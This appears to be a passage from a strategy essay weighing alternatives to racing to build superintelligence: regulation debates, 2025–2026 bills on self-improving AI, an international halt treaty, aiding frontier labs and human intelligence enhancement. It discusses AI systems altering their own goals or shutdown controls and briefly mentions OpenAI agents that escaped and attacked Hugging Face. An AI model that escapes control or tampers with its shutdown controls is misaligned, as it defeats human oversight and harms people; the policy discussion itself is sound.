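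Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that there was "nothing to fight over". He worried about accidents rather than greed. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily choose values that represented all of humanity, and that anyone who did not know how would destroy themselves along with everybody else. He did not believe that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He admitted that no guidelines he could write would keep a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

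Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet been able to do this.

In his answer three days later, also titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard warned that he had no experience of regulation. He proposed requiring any machine that could learn and perform more than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

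He gave more thought to enforcement. In his strict version, only a government project could build such machines, except for harmless uses that inspectors had approved. Powerful chips would contain a lock that kept them from working together in large clusters without a certificate. In a looser version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and convinced them the design was legal. Treaties would create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Police would also recruit informers, because it is hard to build an AI without many people knowing something about it.

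The rule about happiness illustrates Yudkowsky's point. If nobody knows which goal is safe, a law that prescribes one makes every developer repeat the same mistake. The threshold is also outdated. A single data-centre chip can now perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, while the gaming card that Byrnes guesses could run a human-level AI would probably fall below the limit. Hibbard saw this weakness himself, and one of his "wild cards" was a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second.

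His ideas about enforcement have lasted better, because the most capable AI did come from rich organisations with enormous computers. Yudkowsky's doubt about officials still seems right, but a government does not need to recognise a safe design to make developers stop or slow down.

### Laws that slow developers down

Some recent American bills would only provide for studying or testing AI. Representative Brad Sherman has proposed a bill about the danger that AI might become a "creature" with its own objectives (Rep. Sherman's office, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*). Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would create a compulsory testing programme for the most powerful models at the Department of Energy and fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). Officials would learn more about each model, but testing by itself would not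 slow anyone down.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, goes much further. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

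The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that one such trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors say today's models can already automate research, so they seem to be proposing to ban the models the frontier labs now use. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Because the ban covers anyone who develops, possesses or funds such a system, it would apply to a small team and its donors as well as to OpenAI.

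Support for the bill is limited even among people who worry about AI. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

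Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would do something similar. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab, much like the inspectors Hibbard proposed 23 years earlier.

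The best answer to Yudkowsky's challenge so far is a California bill from December 7, 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of their compute that companies could devote to AI that builds more capable successors, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust both limits every quarter, and independent evaluators would check the companies' monthly reports. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

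A compulsory wait slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose again that the first generation of AI takes twelve months and each new generation doubles the speed of research. Ten generations then take just under two years. If research stopped for 14 days between generations, they would take about 28 months, and with a two-month wait, about 42. An endless series of generations would no longer fit into two years, because each would take at least as long as the wait. A real lab would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter.

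The effect of the cap depends on how low it is. In Gan's model, the common rule that made racing labs much safer left them only 0.06% of their compute for capability research, and no legislature is likely to start with a cap that low. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement at a company like Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. Despite these difficulties, the cap is a rule that someone could enforce, and Yudkowsky had never heard anyone propose such a rule.

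The California bill would not help against a small team with a cheap method, because it would cover only the five fastest-moving labs. It is also only a proposal. Congress has not passed any of the federal bills either, and the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments such as its accord with the labs.

### An international halt

One country's law does not stop developers in another, and Casar said some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause for this reason. Industry leaders say they would accept a joint pause. In February 2026, Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Sanders's office.

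MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's AI. Verification is a large part of the plan because the members would not trust one another.

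The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the halt, but without them it would weaken every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous system to a third each year, it would need about 59,000 times less compute after ten years. At Byrnes's much lower estimate of 30% progress a year, it would need about 14 times less. A ban on research should slow this down, though finding out what a few researchers are working on is harder for inspectors than counting chips. If Byrnes is right that a dangerous system needs only about ten chips, a limit on training runs would fail from the start.

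Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has raised two other objections. If chips and methods improve during a halt, someone who breaks it could advance suddenly. Restrictions may also fall mostly on companies that admit they are building dangerous AI, and miss those that say they are only making powerful tools.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he still describes AI as a race that the United States is winning. Other leaders have become more worried. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must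 always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Independent inspectors would make a later halt easier to verify, though neither proposal calls for one.

A small group can influence the people who might sign a treaty. MIRI, which had only about seven full-time communications staff in late 2025, reports that members of Congress found its book valuable and that a Canadian parliamentary committee invited its chief executive to testify. MIRI's account of its own influence is not very strong evidence, but Khanna independently named MIRI as one of the groups whose advice he used for his bill. OpenAI's escaped agents may have changed more minds than any campaign. Sanders mentioned their attack on Hugging Face when he announced his bill, according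 to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Even a successful halt leaves open who should eventually build superintelligence, if anyone should. Many countries could run a single project together, which would end the race between them if every capable country joined. The small group's members could join the project and argue for high safety standards. Byrnes expects such a project to have most of the faults of a small team and to be slower, so an outsider might finish first. Hibbard thought an official project with huge resources would attract talented designers who might otherwise join an illegal one. That would reduce the danger from outsiders, but not from a group that distrusted governments, as many founders in this field do.

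### Making the leaders safer

The group could accept that a frontier lab will probably finish first and try to make that lab safer. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, where it committed to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI and help it instead. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

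At best, such a merger would remove a competitor and give a careful leader more time. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that was 0.2 ahead could maintain a safety level of only 0.25 when enmity was 0.8. If outside help increased its lead to 0.28, its safety level could rise to 0.35. But helping the runner-up would narrow the gap and force the leader to take fewer precautions, even if the runner-up was more careful.

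Anthropic and OpenAI are about a month apart in November 2026, so it is hard to tell which one to help, and each could reasonably think the other should step aside. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it will be most reluctant to step aside when it still has a good chance of winning.

A small group gives up much less by making the same promise. Its members could join the leading lab, where thirty good safety researchers would be useful. But they would have no control over how the lab used their work, and the lab might respond by moving its existing safety staff to other projects.

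The group could publish safety research for every developer to use, so it would not need to predict which one will win. By the earlier calculation of what a careful entrant adds, even a small reduction in the rivals' risk can do more good than a slim chance of winning. The group would not need a decisive lead, and each result could help as soon as it was published. The labs already accept some outside help, such as the independent assessors working inside OpenAI.

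This option would achieve little if guidelines only help people who already understand the problem, as Yudkowsky argued in 2003. A lab might also ignore results that would slow it down. Some safety research speeds up the race, because a model that reliably does what people want is a better product. Training chatbots with human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT a success.

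### Raising human intelligence first

Dai had been suggesting an alternative to Friendly AI since 2004. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. Others would try to delay AI until these people were old enough to work on making it safe. He thought that even if the effort went wrong, the resulting future would be more likely to partly reflect human values.

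In the early 2010s Dai estimated that each of 10,000 clones would cost about $10 million, for a total of about $100 billion, roughly the price of the Apollo programme. One reader objected that nobody could clone a human, and that the method used for Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages and early deaths for each success. Embryo selection looked more practical but required large studies to find the relevant genes. Another reader doubted that the clones would match von Neumann, because chance also affects how a brain develops.

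Time is a bigger problem than money. A child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053. Clune gives fully self-improving AI a 50% chance within five years, so the plan would need a halt longer than the decade or two Yudkowsky is said to hope for. The group could pursue the plan during a halt, but could hardly use it to replace one.

Yudkowsky doubted that enhancing people was necessarily easier or safer than building a Friendly AI, but wrote that he might "switch jobs" if he found a good enough enhancement technique. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Dai replied that trying to build a Friendly AI could do harm by taking resources away from enhancement. He argued that if unfriendly AI was about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI was much harder, the attempt would make it more likely that unfriendly AI came first.

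Byrnes objects that more geniuses would speed up everything. Most of today's geniuses do not work on making AI safe, and he thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and the research to make it safe will take twenty. If twice as many brilliant people work on both, and both go twice as fast, superintelligence will take five years and the safety research will take ten, so superintelligence will still arrive first.

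Byrnes considers several ways the plan might still work. He finds that intelligence and good judgement about AI have little to do with each other, and he has not noticed any sign that people clever enough to build dangerous AI, but not to see the danger, would see it if they were cleverer. A few thousand geniuses would not necessarily end up in charge either, since millions of people are already more intelligent than the politicians and executives who make the decisions. Selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence might help, but the science does not exist, and he sees no reason why parents would use it mainly to produce people who cared about AI safety.

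These are good objections to raising intelligence while the race continues, but they are weaker against Dai's full proposal, in which a halt is meant to hold back AI while the children grow up. During an effective halt, the extra geniuses could speed up safety research without speeding up AI nearly as much. However, they might also discover a way to build AI with so few resources that someone could do it secretly, and then the halt would fail sooner.

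Very few people have tried to carry out the plan. Around 2011, someone circulated a paper arguing for enhancement first, and most of its roughly two dozen readers reportedly agreed or nearly agreed. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI discouraged them from pursuing it. Another participant in the 2025 discussion remembers people assuming that MIRI was already working on it.

### The alternatives compared

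The table also includes racing, since Byrnes wanted a comparison with the original plan.

| Option | If superintelligence needs little compute | What thirty people can do | If the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws | Inspectors will probably miss small projects | Draft rules and persuade legislators | The labs keep racing, perhaps under weak rules |
| International halt | It buys little time unless it also stops research | Draft agreements and advise governments | The race resumes, possibly with better chips and methods |
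| Helping the leading lab | It helps only if that lab gets there first | Join the lab or work with it | The lab gets faster but no safer |
| Safety research for everyone | It helps if it applies to the new kind of AI and unknown groups use it | Do the research themselves | Time and money are lost, and AI may advance faster |
| Raising human intelligence | It is almost certainly too slow | Fund early research and argue for more | Dangerous research speeds up too |
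| Racing | The team has some chance of winning | Try to find the method and finish secretly | The race speeds up, or the team causes the disaster |

Safety research is the easiest of these for a small group to begin, because nobody else has to agree to it. Laws and treaties could do far more good, but thirty people can only contribute to them, and governments may still refuse. A failed campaign would probably do less harm than a failed race, and it might leave the public better informed. But a campaign could also lead to a badly written law that restricts the careful companies and not the others.

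The alternatives to racing look weakest if Byrnes is right that superintelligence would take little compute to build. He supports trying to delay it but expects someone to build it eventually, and he thinks everyone will probably die after that. But racing would not be much safer then, because the team would also have to stop everyone else who could use the same method.

Several of the alternatives also help one another. A halt would give safety researchers more time, and their results would help governments decide when to end the halt. Racing is hard to combine with campaigning for a halt, because a group secretly building superintelligence would have to hide from the inspectors it was asking governments to send to other developers.
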